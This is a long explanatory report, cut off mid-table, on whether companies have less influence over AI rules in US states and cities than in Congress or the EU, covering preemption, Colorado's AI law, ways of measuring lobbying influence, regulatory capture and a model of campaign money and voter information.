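# Is industry influence over AI rules weaker at state and city level?

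## How cities, states, Congress and the European Union make AI rules

In the United States, Congress, city councils, county boards, and state legislatures, governors and agencies all make rules for artificial intelligence (AI). In Europe, the most important rules come from the European Union (EU). Companies that build, sell and use AI try to shape these rules. Many people who follow this lawmaking think the companies have less influence in states and cities than in Washington or Brussels.

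States have recently passed more AI laws than Congress. Colorado passed the first broad state AI law in 2024. In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, Brennen (2026) counted 159 new state AI laws in 2025 and another 109 by 1 July 2026. Over the same years Congress passed narrow measures, such as the 2025 Take It Down Act on intimate images published without the subject's consent, but no general law on how companies may build or use AI. In a November 2026 letter, John Hickenlooper, a Democratic senator from Colorado, told the two candidates for Senate majority leader that the chamber was "acting too slowly" (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026).

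A count of laws is weak evidence that companies can stop a bill in Washington but not in Denver or Albany. Congress often fails to act for reasons that have little to do with any one industry, because the parties disagree and most bills have needed 60 of the Senate's 100 votes. States can also pass a law and later remove most of its substance. Brennen, whose count makes the states look active, also reported the "near total collapse" in 2026 of broad state protections against discrimination by algorithms. Comparing industry influence therefore also requires knowing who can make which decisions and when companies can intervene.

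In these debates, "industry" loosely covers AI developers, large technology firms, businesses that use AI on customers or workers, and the investors and trade groups behind them. These groups do not always want the same thing.

### What each level can decide

Cities and counties have the least power of their own. The US Constitution does not mention them; states create them and can take their powers back. Some states follow Dillon's Rule, under which a city has only the powers the state grants it and those that necessarily follow from them. Others give cities "home rule", a general authority over local affairs, though the state legislature can usually override them on matters that concern the whole state. Many states mix the two.

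Within those limits, a city's strongest power over AI is now its control of land use, because data centres (the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models) need land and building permits. Brennen found that by July 2026 dozens of cities had paused data-centre building and a handful had banned it permanently. A city also controls its own purchasing and staff, which allowed San Francisco to bar its departments from using facial recognition in 2019. Some cities can also set rules for local businesses, as New York City did in 2021 when it required employers to get a yearly bias audit of their automated hiring tools. These powers give a city little control over how a company trains a model in another state.

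States have far wider authority than cities. They can legislate on almost anything that the federal Constitution or a valid federal law does not bar. Most of the law that governs everyday dealings between people and businesses is state law, including consumer protection, much of employment law, insurance, professional licensing, and tort law, which lets injured people sue whoever caused the harm. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, in *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session*, describe bills in Maryland and Michigan that would extend tort-style liability to AI developers for defective designs and for failing to warn users.

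Much state AI law depends on the difference between a developer, which makes an AI system, and a deployer, which uses one on people. Deployers include employers that use software to rank job applicants, landlords that use it to screen tenants, and public agencies that use it to sort benefit claims. Colorado's current law, which legislators passed in 2026 to replace the 2024 one, divides liability in discrimination suits according to each side's share of the fault, as the Taiwanese reporter 葉 (2026) explained in *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*. Developers and deployers therefore each have a reason to push duties onto the other, which is one way interests within the industry conflict.

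A frontier developer is a company that trains the largest and most capable models. Lawmakers need a definition that courts can apply, so they usually base it on computing power or revenue. California's 2025 safety law covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts the heaviest duties on those that also have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. This definition excludes nearly every company that uses AI and most that make it.

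Congress can override both state and city laws, a power called preemption. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state one, and Congress can also forbid states to legislate on a subject at all. Floor preemption sets a minimum and lets states be stricter. The federal minimum wage works this way, and many states set a higher one. Ceiling preemption stops states from going further, as when Congress deregulated airlines in 1978 and barred states from regulating fares. A company that faces strict state laws therefore benefits from a weak federal law only if that law sets a ceiling.

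In 2026 members of Congress drafted bills that would override state AI laws to quite different extents. A June draft by Representatives Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would have displaced state frontier-model laws for three years but spared laws on how people use AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The two sponsors then narrowed it and introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act. According to an announcement on Capitol Releases, that version would preempt the states only on the catastrophic risks the bill addresses, and would leave them child safety, privacy, consumer protection and their own purchasing. In September Senate negotiators were working on another draft, which paired a legal duty of care for AI firms with an override of state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reported in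 *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

A president cannot repeal a state law by order, but he can put legal and financial pressure on states. In December 2025, Donald Trump set up a task force in the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and asked the Commerce Department to explore withholding broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. Brennen saw signs that the pressure worked in part. By July 2026, 29 states had enacted AI laws, down from 39 by the same date a year earlier, although the total number of laws fell only from 121 to 109. After the November 2026 elections gave Democrats both chambers of Congress, Giella (2026) reported in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* that Van Hollen, a candidate for Senate majority leader, had a plan, not yet enacted, to require independent evaluation of the leading AI companies.

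The EU makes law for 27 member states. Its executive, the European Commission, proposes laws. The elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of national ministers, can amend a proposal and must agree on one text. The AI Act is a regulation, the type of EU law that binds people and companies directly, without a national law to carry it out. On most subjects the Act covers, member states may not add their own restrictions on AI systems unless it allows them, as it does for stronger worker protections.

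European lawmaking also has a standards-writing stage that American legislatures mostly lack. The AI Act states its duties in general terms and leaves the technical detail to two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, whose committees rely heavily on company engineers. A company that follows the finished standards is legally presumed to comply with the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated in October 2026, the two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the missing standards became one of the official reasons for postponing the Act's rules on high-risk systems.

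### One bill through a US state

A bill starts with a sponsor, whom a company can lobby before there is anything to vote on. Lobbying means contacting officials, through a company's own employees or hired professionals, to change a law or rule. Legislators in many states work part-time with few staff, so lobbyists' expertise and ready-made wording are useful to them. Lobbying is legal everywhere in the United States. The federal government and every state require lobbyists to register and report, but each uses its own definitions.

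The presiding officer then sends the bill to a committee, which holds a hearing, takes testimony and can rewrite the text. Most bills go no further. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan report that the National Conference of State Legislatures tracked 589 AI bills aimed at the private sector in 2025, while Brennen counted 159 AI laws on all subjects that year. The counts use different definitions, so they don't give an exact passage rate, but most proposals clearly fail. A company can testify, offer amendments or ask the chair not to schedule a vote, and a request to the chair may leave no public trace. In California, the appropriations committees decide hundreds of bills at a time, at two hearings a year, without debating each one.

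If the committee approves the bill, the full chamber votes, and then the other chamber repeats the process (Nebraska has only one chamber). Both chambers must pass the same text before the session ends. Many sessions last only a few months, so opponents who don't have the votes to defeat a bill can sometimes block it by delaying it.

Elections also affect the floor vote. A super PAC (political action committee) may raise and spend unlimited amounts on advertising for or against candidates, but it may not give them money or coordinate with them. Its main effect may come before any election, if legislators who expect such advertising vote with it in mind, but that is very hard to observe.

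Next the governor signs or vetoes the bill, and lobbying focuses on that one office. Maine's governor vetoed a state-wide pause on data centres in 2026. In New York, the governor can also sign a bill on condition that the legislature later passes agreed changes, known as a chapter amendment. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, New York's safety law for frontier developers, on those terms, and the changes made it nearly identical to California's law. The vote and the signature alone don't reflect these changes.

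An AI law can still change after it is signed, because legislators often set a start date a year or more away. Companies can use that time to ask for a delay or a rewrite. Colorado is the clearest case. Its legislators passed a broad AI law in 2024, then repealed and replaced it on 14 May 2026, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). Zweifel-Keegan notes in *A view from DC* (2026) that the state never implemented the first version.

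Many statutes also leave key terms for an agency to define. The new Colorado law applies when an automated tool "materially influences" a decision about someone's job, home, loan or health care, and the state attorney general writes the rules that determine what that phrase means in practice. Anyone may comment on the drafts, and the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business federation, did so twice. In the second round, Crenshaw (2026) asked in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the duties begin at least twelve months after the final rules. He also objected to a draft provision under which the state would presume material influence if a human reviewer looked at the tool's output and the decision matched it. He argued that a trained reviewer may reach the same answer independently, so the test confuses correlation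 with causation and penalises accurate tools.

Crenshaw thanked the attorney general's office for "constructive revisions" after the first round and supported its choice between two competing definitions of the key term. The office had kept the start date of 1 January 2027 but promised to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations". The Chamber called that promise too vague to plan around and asked for a binding version. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that technology, banking and other business groups pressed for changes at the same time. This looks like a partial success for business, but the office might have made the revisions without the comments.

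The strength of enforcement depends largely on who may sue. 葉 reports that only the attorney general may sue under the Colorado law, and that until 2030 a company that breaks the rules gets 60 days to fix the problem unless the breach was deliberate or repeated. Without private lawsuits, enforcement depends on the budget and priorities of one office. In most states the attorney general is an elected politician, who needs campaign money and can be lobbied like any other.

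Last, a company or trade group can go to court and argue that a law violates free speech, unduly burdens trade between states or conflicts with federal law. The National Retail Federation has challenged, on free-speech grounds, a New York law that makes sellers disclose when an algorithm sets a price from personal data. A lawsuit can delay enforcement even if the company later loses. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over Colorado's 2024 law in April 2026, and Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that enforcement was still suspended in October, by which time the state had already replaced that law. Zweifel-Keegan, writing on 20 November, still treated 1 January 2027 as the compliance deadline for the replacement.

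Unions, consumer groups and safety advocates can also act at all of these points. They can testify, file comments and lobby governors, and in about half the states citizens can put a law on the ballot themselves. City rules go through fewer stages, often a council vote and a mayor's signature, but a state legislature can cancel them.

### The main rules in December 2026

No city or state rule covers the whole country, so the first two rows of the table give the leading examples. New York's start date comes from AI Law Tracker, a compliance website. The EU's row draws on the Parliament's briefing and the European Commission's *AI Act* page, which lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and, from December 2026, apps that make fake nude images of real people.

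| Level | Main AI rule | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| City or county | No single rule; local pauses and bans on data-centre building are the most widespread recent examples | Dozens of cities had adopted pauses by July 2026, and a handful had permanent bans |
| US state | Colorado's law on automated decisions (SB 26-189); safety laws for frontier developers in California, New York and Illinois | Colorado's and New York's start on 1 January 2027; California's is in force; Illinois's governor has signed |
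| US federal | No broad AI law; the FRONTIER Act is one of several proposals | Not passed; bills still pending lapse when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027 |
| European Union | AI Act | Partly in force; the rules for high-risk systems start in December 2027 and August 2028, after a postponement in 2026 |

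## What counts as industry influence and how to measure it

Industry influence is the difference between the rule that exists and the rule that would exist if the industry had not tried to change it. For example, the Colorado attorney general's revisions to the draft rules count as industry influence only if the US Chamber of Commerce's comments caused them. Nobody can observe the rule that would have existed otherwise, so influence is hard to prove even though lobbying is easy to document. This is the central difficulty in The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*.

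Researchers and journalists measure influence indirectly, through what they can observe, such as how much companies spend, whom they meet and how often they get what they want. Each of these can overstate or understate influence.

### Spending, access and getting one's way

*Does Money Buy Power?* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007) describes a campaign that telephone companies began in 1999 against a 3% federal tax on phone bills. They looked certain to win. They had nearly 100 groups behind them, a former White House counsel as a lobbyist and no organised opponents, and the House passed their bill with two votes against. Then the Senate ran out of time, the budget surplus disappeared, and the tax stayed despite the campaign's heavy spending.

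Influence is harder to spot when companies spend nothing. Suppose a legislator leaves the right to sue out of her AI bill because she expects a fight with technology companies and has no time for one. The companies may not know the bill exists, yet they are the reason it is weak. Whether this counts as influence depends on how far back one looks. If she fears them because they defeated a similar bill last year, that earlier lobbying also weakened this one. But she may just be overestimating them, in which case they benefit without having done anything.

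Access is the chance to put one's case to an official, who may listen and change nothing. Alexander Love studied 854 federal rules and found that about two-thirds of the times an agency cited a public comment, the citation came with no change to the binding text, according to Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. Leech and colleagues point out that groups often give money to legislators who already agree with them or who control an issue's progress, so a donation followed by a friendly vote is weak evidence of influence. Influence is harder to judge when a senator meets an AI developer six times and then adopts its definition of an AI system, which a university witness had also proposed. She might have chosen the same wording without the meetings.

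Preference attainment measures how closely a final rule matches what a group asked for, but not whether the group caused the match. For example, a governor who campaigned against regulating AI may veto a bill that the industry opposes. The industry gets what it wanted, but it has no influence on the veto if he would have vetoed the bill anyway. However, if a super PAC with industry money helped elect him, the industry's influence came earlier, and a study of the veto alone would miss it.

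### Capture

The word "capture" has a narrower meaning than its common use for any industry success. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. His classic case was an established firm that wants licensing rules because they keep competitors out. Dickinson (2026) uses this argument against new AI laws in *Law Proofing the Future* because he expects the largest technology firms to shape the rules meant to restrain them.

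Daniel Carpenter and David Moss of Harvard set a stricter test, quoted in The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* Regulation must shift away from the public interest and towards the industry's interests, it must do so "consistently or repeatedly", and the industry must bring this about through its own intent and action. Capture in this sense is a lasting condition, so one bad amendment doesn't qualify.

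A company can have influence without capturing anyone. If its engineers show a regulator that a badly written threshold would cover ordinary spam filters, and the regulator fixes it, the industry has changed the rule and the public may be better off. An agency that never investigates anyone may look captured when the actual reason is that the legislature funded only two employees. That would be capture only if the industry had worked to keep the budget small.

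The hardest part of the test is defining the public interest. The law professor Engstrom (2013) notes that nobody can say policy has moved away from the public interest without first saying what it is. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggested using the statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld as a yardstick. An agency that drifts from its statute towards the industry would then look captured. This yardstick works poorly for AI because much of the lobbying is about what the statute itself will require.

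### Three ways of measuring influence

The easiest method is to compare demands with outcomes. A researcher lists the points in dispute, identifies each group's position from its letters and testimony, and checks the final text against them. This uses public records and can cover hundreds of bills. But it measures preference attainment, meaning whether a group got what it wanted, so it can't distinguish a company that changed a law from one that would have gotten the same result anyway. Stated demands may also differ from real goals, since a lobbyist may ask for five things to get two.

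In process tracing, a researcher follows one bill closely, putting drafts, calendars, emails and interviews in order and looking for signs that a demand produced a change, such as a company's wording turning up in the next draft. The researcher must also test rival explanations, for example that a budget office raised the same objection. This method gives the best evidence about cause, but private conversations leave few records, and the people involved have reasons to mislead, since lobbyists like to claim credit in front of clients and legislators like to deny that anyone swayed them.

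A researcher can also compare similar governments, such as two states with the same party in power and nearly the same bill, where only one saw heavy lobbying. *Looking for Influence in All the Wrong Places* (Anzia 2019) recommends states and cities for such comparisons because so many of them make policy on the same issues. The main problem is that companies choose where to lobby and spend most where a strict bill looks likely to pass, so heavy lobbying and strict laws can appear together even if the lobbying weakened all of those laws. States also copy one another, so a company's success in one state can weaken a bill in another where it did not lobby.

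### Money and results on 98 federal issues

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) is the largest test of whether money wins, and it compared what each side wanted with what it got. To avoid studying only famous fights, the team sampled lobbyists from federal disclosure reports, with the most active organisations most likely to be picked, and asked each lobbyist which issue they had dealt with most recently. This produced 98 issues, from trade with China to how a government health programme paid social workers in nursing homes. The team interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002, collected data on over 1,000 groups, and followed each issue for about four years. They grouped everyone involved into 214 "sides" that each wanted the same result, and scored a side 2 if it got what it wanted, 1 if it got part and 0 if it got nothing.

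Resources barely predicted success. The team correlated each group's success with its campaign donations, lobbying spending, former officials on staff, members and assets. None of the correlations reached 0.1, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship. On the issues where the team could compare sides, the side that spent more on lobbying won 52% of the time and the side that gave more campaign money won 47% of the time, both close to the 50% expected by chance.

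The pattern changes a little on the 19 issues where one side was far richer than the other. Richer defenders of the existing policy won six times out of seven. Richer challengers won five times out of twelve, hardly better than the overall rate of policy change, which was 40 of 98 issues. These are small numbers, but a statistical model of all the sides gives similar results. Moving a defending side from the 20th to the 80th percentile in relative resources raised its chance of keeping the policy for two years from 76% to 94%. For challengers, the same move raised the chance of change from 17% to 32%. Both effects faded by the fourth year. The president's position mattered more than resources. If the administration wanted change, the defenders' chance of keeping the policy fell from 88% to 29%.

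On this evidence, money helps most when a group wants to prevent change. AI companies usually want that when a state considers its first AI law, but they are seeking change when they ask Congress to override state laws.

The study may still understate influence. Its authors note that a policy in place for years may already reflect the industry's past wins. Anzia adds that a group that has won nearly everything has little left to ask for, so it looks weak in a study that counts only changes. On 58 of the 98 issues nothing changed in four years, which can mean either that lobbyists failed or that they had succeeded long before.

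The effect of spending is also hard to see when both sides spend. When one side mobilises, the other tends to follow, and Baumgartner and colleagues found that the two sides' resources rose together. If both sides double their budgets, the result may stay the same, yet either side might lose if it stopped spending. Money could then have a large counterfactual influence without correlating with winning. Rich and poor groups also joined the same coalitions, and because all members of a coalition share one result, a group's own wealth can't predict that result well. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) offers another way to reconcile the study with the common view that lobbies run Washington. It proposes that total spending cancels out, while the positions of a few long-established groups still affect what passes.

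Finally, the sample was drawn from what lobbyists were working on, so it misses issues that never arose, such as proposals that legislators dropped before anyone lobbied on them. The data also predate the 2010 court rulings that opened the way for super PACs, and they cover only the federal government.

### Research on AI policy

Most research on influence over AI rules describes channels and does not measure effects. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews with AI policy experts, held in January and February 2024. The experts came from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed them a list of channels of influence and asked which mattered.

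In 15 interviews, experts named agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence, meaning that companies steer officials towards some problems and solutions and away from others. Their examples included the argument that regulation would lose the United States a race with China, and companies' voluntary safety commitments, which can become the template for law. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence through academic research in 10, and control of information in 9. Only four interviewees thought that donations and gifts already mattered much. These figures measure how often experts named a channel, not how far it moved a rule. But if the experts are right, lobbying totals leave out much of the activity that matters most.

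Wei and colleagues define capture more loosely than Carpenter and Moss do, counting even a single policy that harms the public interest if industry influence produced it. Even so, most of their interviewees did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured. The interviewees mainly feared weak rules or none, and few worried about rules that shut out competitors, the danger Stigler described. The interviews took place before Colorado passed its 2024 law and dealt mostly with Washington, so they offer little direct evidence about states and cities.

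*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, has since mapped how the industry tries to shape policy. Zeerak Talat, a co-author, told the Scottish magazine Holyrood, in *AI companies adopting playbook of big tobacco and big pharma*, that the team could not draw a causal link between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of power.

In November 2026, Tran and colleagues tested one suspected channel of influence, information capture, in which companies gain control over regulators by overwhelming them with technical material that nobody else can match. The team used language models to extract the sources cited in 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal requests concerning AI. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, and universities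 cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. Many commenters cited their own organisation's work, but 38 of them, from several sectors, accounted for over half of these self-citations.

The team concluded that public comments alone give little support to the theory, which is fair, but the question was narrow. A company that can call an agency's director has less need to support its comments with citations, and a short comment from a large employer may carry weight because of who sent it. The study could not measure what regulators did with the comments, partly because many of the requests have not led to a rule.

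### Scoring an invented bill

An example shows how much a score depends on choices made before scoring begins. A hypothetical state bill on AI tools that rank job applicants has five provisions, and a trade group for AI developers has a position on each. Following Baumgartner and colleagues, the group scores 2 if it gets what it asked for, 1 if it gets part of it, and 0 if it gets nothing. After the bill passes, the governor sends it back with changes, as some states allow, and signs it once the legislature accepts them. A year later, the legislature amends the law.

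| Provision | What the developers want | Introduction | Passage | Signature | Amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may sue | Only the attorney general | Anyone harmed: 0 | Anyone harmed, if the company fails to fix the problem in 60 days: 1 | Only the attorney general: 2 | No change: 2 |
| Audit | Companies review themselves | Outside audit every year: 0 | No change: 0 | Outside audit every three years: 1 | No change: 1 |
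| Who pays for discrimination | Only the employer using the tool | Developer and employer each liable for the full loss: 0 | Each pays its share: 1 | No change: 1 | Only the employer: 2 |
| Notice to applicants | Accept as written | Required: 2 | No change: 2 | No change: 2 | No change: 2 |
| Start date | After two years | After six months: 0 | After one year: 1 | No change: 1 | After two years: 2 |
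| **Total out of 10** | | **2** | **5** | **7** | **9** |

A researcher who stopped at passage would report an even result, while one who waited for the amendment would report that the developers won almost everything. The total also weights every provision equally. Giving the audit triple weight, because it is the part that would catch a faulty tool, lowers the final score from 90% to 79%.

The choice of baseline changes the result more. Compared with the bill as introduced, the developers gained seven of the eight points still open to them. But they lost ground compared with the law before the bill, because the state now requires audits and notices that it did not require before, and they failed if their aim was to have no law at all.

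Neither baseline is the rule that would have existed without the developers' lobbying. Suppose the sponsor included the right to sue only as something to trade away, the judiciary committee always meant to divide liability by share, and the attorney general needed a year to prepare. Without any lobbying, the final law would then have scored 6, so the developers' influence was worth three points. Now suppose instead that all three assumptions are false, and that the sponsor's first draft also required state approval before any tool went on sale, until a company talked her out of it. With that sixth provision included, the developers' score rose from 2 to 11 out of 12, a gain of nine points, of which the public record shows only seven. The same law could therefore reflect three points of influence or nine. A comparison between a state and Congress needs at least to use the same baseline for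 both.

Bills that never pass raise the problem again. Suppose three other AI bills died in committee that session and the developers had opposed all of them. Each scores 10 out of 10, and the average over the four bills is 9.75. If the developers had wanted one of the three, perhaps a bill to cancel city rules on AI, it scores 0 and the average is 7.25. Most bills die whatever companies do, often because the calendar is crowded, so counting every death as an industry victory overstates lobbyists' influence. Leaving dead bills out understates it, because it drops the bills that companies blocked most completely. The choice matters most for Congress, where counting dead bills gives the industry a nearly perfect score and ignoring them leaves almost nothing to score. Tracing why particular bills died avoids both errors.

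The example has so far treated the developers as the whole industry. Employers that use the tools agree with them on four provisions, but want only developers to be liable for discrimination. The two groups have the same scores, 2, 5 and 7, until the amendment. It raises the developers' score to 9 but leaves the employers' at 7, because employers gain a point from the later start date and lose one from the new liability rule. Averaging the two scores would give 8, which matches neither group's score.

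AI developers can also disagree with each other, as they did over SB 53, California's 2025 safety law. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that its competitors have to spend money to catch up. A researcher who counts every strict rule as a defeat for industry would misclassify the rules such a company wanted.

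## Why smaller governments might be easier or harder to capture

The debate over whether smaller governments are easier to capture long predates AI lobbying, and most of the research concerns pollution, electricity and taxes. Much of it depends on facts about the industry, such as whether it can move and whether it has organised opponents, so a conclusion about power companies may not apply to AI.

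### Reasons to expect more influence in small governments

The oldest argument is about the number of competing groups. James Madison wrote *Federalist 10* (1787) to defend the proposed US Constitution. It traced most political conflict to the unequal distribution of property and argued that a large republic would limit the damage. "The smaller the society, the fewer probably will be the distinct parties," Madison wrote, and with few parties, one can more easily become a majority and oppress the rest.

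Madison worried about majorities and expected a minority, such as a single trade, to be outvoted. The political scientist Grant McConnell applied the argument to organised minorities in *Private Power and American Democracy* (1966). He argued that in a small constituency a well-organised group, such as the large farmers, meets few organised opponents and can settle matters informally, while in a larger one it meets rivals. Anzia makes a similar point. Groups had mobilised on both sides of almost all of the 98 federal issues that Baumgartner and colleagues followed, but state and especially local governments probably have fewer active groups, so each group is less likely to face a direct opponent.

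Business does not necessarily win where fewer groups are active, however. Anzia notes that 34% of government employees belong to unions, compared with fewer than 7% of private-sector workers, and most government jobs are in states and cities. Researchers who rank the most influential groups in each state regularly find teachers' unions competing with chambers of commerce for first place. A teachers' union might face no organised opponent on a bill about AI in classrooms.

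Voters also know less about state and local politics and take less part in them, so an official who does a company a favour is less likely to lose votes over it. But attention depends on the issue as well as the level of government. A clause deep in a federal spending bill may get no coverage, while a whole town hears about a plan for an airport. Hahn, Layne-Farrar and Passell describe in *Federalism and Regulation* how local activists in Orange County, California, stopped the conversion of the El Toro air base into a commercial airport, even though the region badly needed the capacity.

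Many state legislators also have little help in writing laws. Hertel-Fernandez (2014), in *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?*, studied the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which offers such help. Through ALEC, companies and mostly Republican legislators agree on ready-made bills, which the legislators then introduce in their own states. ALEC also provides research, talking points and expert witnesses, but makes no campaign donations. One Oregon legislator who valued ALEC had only two staff members, his wife, who worked half-time, and an aide who came in three days a week.

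Hertel-Fernandez compared an internal ALEC scorecard, which listed 231 enactments of its bills in 1995, with a survey of state legislators from the same year. His statistical model predicted about 14 ALEC laws in a state where legislators spent the least time on policy and about two where they spent the most. It also predicted that the least professional legislatures, judged by pay, staff budgets and session length, would enact eleven more ALEC laws than the most professional ones in the most conservative state, but only three more in the most liberal state, a difference that could have been due to chance. In ten states he studied more closely, legislators who held no committee leadership post took about 17% of their bills from ALEC, while those with three or more posts took 7%.

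These are correlations from one year and one organisation. Hertel-Fernandez acknowledges he cannot show that, with more staff, the same legislators would have rejected the bills. He also reports that the political scientist Lynda Powell expects the opposite, with interest groups having more sway in full-time legislatures. A seat there is worth more, so campaigns cost more and donors matter more. Both could be right, because ready-made bills and campaign money are different ways of influencing a legislator.

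Anyone who can write a ready-made bill can also offer it to legislators. In 2019, the Center for Public Integrity reported finding 10,000 cases of legislators introducing copied bills. The groups that supply these bills range from car dealers to anti-smoking campaigners, and an AI safety group could supply them too. But business had a head start, and when Hertel-Fernandez wrote, no group on the left had anything like ALEC's money or membership.

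Finally, a company can threaten to leave. Moving to another state is easier than moving abroad, so a governor has more reason than a president to take the threat seriously. The law professor Peter Swire argued in *The Race to Laxity and the Race to Undesirability* (1996) that bargaining over pollution rules favours the company even when nobody is corrupt, because the company can estimate its profits fairly accurately while the state has to guess what cleaner air is worth. The state loses the company if it demands too much, but if it demands too little, the company accepts and the mistake may go unnoticed. Officials who want to please industry can also use competition with other states as an excuse, even if the competition isn't real.

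Richard Revesz, another law professor, objected that a state that accepts more pollution for higher wages may be giving its residents what they want. Swire replied that this assumes officials can measure costs and benefits perfectly and for free. A more important objection for AI is that leaving a state only helps a company if the rule depends on where the company is located. A limit on factory smoke applies to factories in the state, but a rule about products sold there applies to every seller, so a company that moves its headquarters to Texas still has to comply unless it also stops selling in the state it left.

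### Reasons to expect less

Officials in small governments live among the people they represent. A few dozen angry residents can fill a council chamber, and their votes may decide the next election. *The Distortion Gap* (Moore and Giovinazzo, 2011) cites research by Wood from the early 1990s on the Clean Air Act, a federal law that states help to carry out. Wood found that states changed their policies in response to local citizens' groups, while the federal Environmental Protection Agency largely did not respond to such pressure.

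Lobbyists can get close to local officials too. In a document that Hertel-Fernandez found, ALEC's national legislative chairman recommended the states to business because their legislators were "more accessible than Congressmen". He said that members of Congress dealt with professional lobbyists through their staffs, while state legislators talked directly to people from the industry.

A company that wants to avoid regulation altogether has to win in many places, since the United States has 50 states and almost 90,000 local governments. The law professor Jonathan Macey argued in 1990 that interest groups usually prefer federal law because one statute saves them the cost of fifty campaigns. In his account, Congress leaves an issue to the states when an industry has already invested in the existing state rules, when the politically rewarding policy differs widely from state to state, or when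 members of Congress want to avoid blame for a divisive decision. Roderick Hills argued in 2007 that businesses ask for federal standards because state laws respond to local public interests.

Revesz applied similar reasoning to the environment. In *Federalism and Environmental Regulation* he lists three standard arguments for federal control, including that business outweighs environmental interests in state politics. The usual explanation is that each person breathing dirty air has too little at stake to organise, while each polluter has a lot. But people who cannot organise within one state should find it even harder to organise across the country. Schroeder reports Revesz's view that, on this logic, it is hard to understand why any federal environmental laws exist. In 2001 Revesz concluded that there was no empirical basis for thinking lobbying weakens regulation more at one level than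 the other, and that interest groups might even distort federal policy more.

Companies can lower the cost of fighting in many places by sharing it through a trade association and reusing the same text. When cities began requiring paid sick leave, the National Restaurant Association worked with ALEC on a model state bill to cancel those rules, according to Hertel-Fernandez. Companies could then win once in a state capital instead of fighting in every city. They also need to lobby only where a bill might pass. Their opponents have to lobby in the same places, often with less money.

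A federal law that overrides state AI laws can save a company as much as defeating all fifty of them. Suppose that complying with each state's law costs a company $2 million a year and that all fifty laws are different. Defeating one state bill would save $2 million a year, while a federal override would save $100 million. If a single compliance system satisfies every state, the fifty laws together cost about $2 million a year, and a company that defeats forty-nine of them still pays nearly the full amount. To avoid that cost, it has to win in every state or get a federal override.

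Only a federal law that bars stricter state rules has this value, because blocking a bill in Congress leaves every state free to act. Such a law also attracts opponents, since they could lose laws in all fifty states at once. Macey's argument therefore explains why companies want federal preemption, but it doesn't show that they can get it.

### A model of campaign money and uninformed voters

The economists Pranab Bardhan and Dilip Mookherjee combined several of these factors in one mathematical model in *Capture and Governance at Local and National Levels* (2000). They use "capture" more loosely than Carpenter and Moss, to mean that policy gives extra weight to the people behind a lobby.

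In the model, a country has many districts of equal size, each with poor, middle-income and rich voters. Two parties announce policies and, if elected, carry them out. Some voters in each class are informed, and richer voters are more likely to be. Informed voters choose based on the two policies and any loyalty to a party. Uninformed voters respond to party loyalty and to how much each party spends on its campaign. Only the rich have a lobby, which some of them pay into and the others benefit from for free. The lobby offers each party campaign money that depends on the policy the party announces.

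Each party therefore faces a trade-off. A policy that favours the rich costs it votes among informed poor and middle-income voters, but brings in money that wins over uninformed ones. Bardhan and Mookherjee show that each party ends up choosing the policy that maximises this sum:

βₚαₚUₚ + βₘαₘUₘ + βᵣ(αᵣ + ℓχG)Uᵣ

The letters p, m and r stand for the poor, middle-income and rich classes. For each class, β is its share of the population, α is the fraction who are informed, and U is how well off the policy makes its members. The lobby adds ℓχG to the weight of each rich voter, where ℓ is the fraction of the rich who contribute, χ is the power of campaign money and G is the party's chance of winning. The power of campaign money is the share of all voters who are uninformed, multiplied by a constant for how easily advertising moves them. If everyone is informed, χ is zero, all voters count equally,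 and the policy maximises average welfare.

An invented example illustrates how much information matters. Suppose half the voters are poor, 40% are middle-income and 10% are rich, and that 40%, 60% and 90% of these classes, respectively, are informed in national elections. Then 47% of all voters are uninformed. If the other constants multiply to 1, for simplicity, the lobby adds 0.47 to a rich voter's weight. A rich voter then counts for 0.90 + 0.47 = 1.37 and a poor voter for 0.40, a ratio of 3.4 to 1.

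Suppose that in local elections only 20% of poor voters, 40% of middle-income voters and 80% of rich voters are informed. The uninformed share of voters then rises to 66%, and a rich voter counts for 1.46 and a poor voter for 0.20, a ratio of 7.3 to 1. Without a lobby, the local ratio would still be 4 to 1, because parties gain little by pleasing people who don't know what they promise. Poor information therefore helps the rich by making their money more useful and everyone else's interests count for less.

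Other differences between the levels can push the other way:

| Condition | Where capture is greater | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Voters know more about national politics | Local | Campaign money can win over fewer voters nationally |
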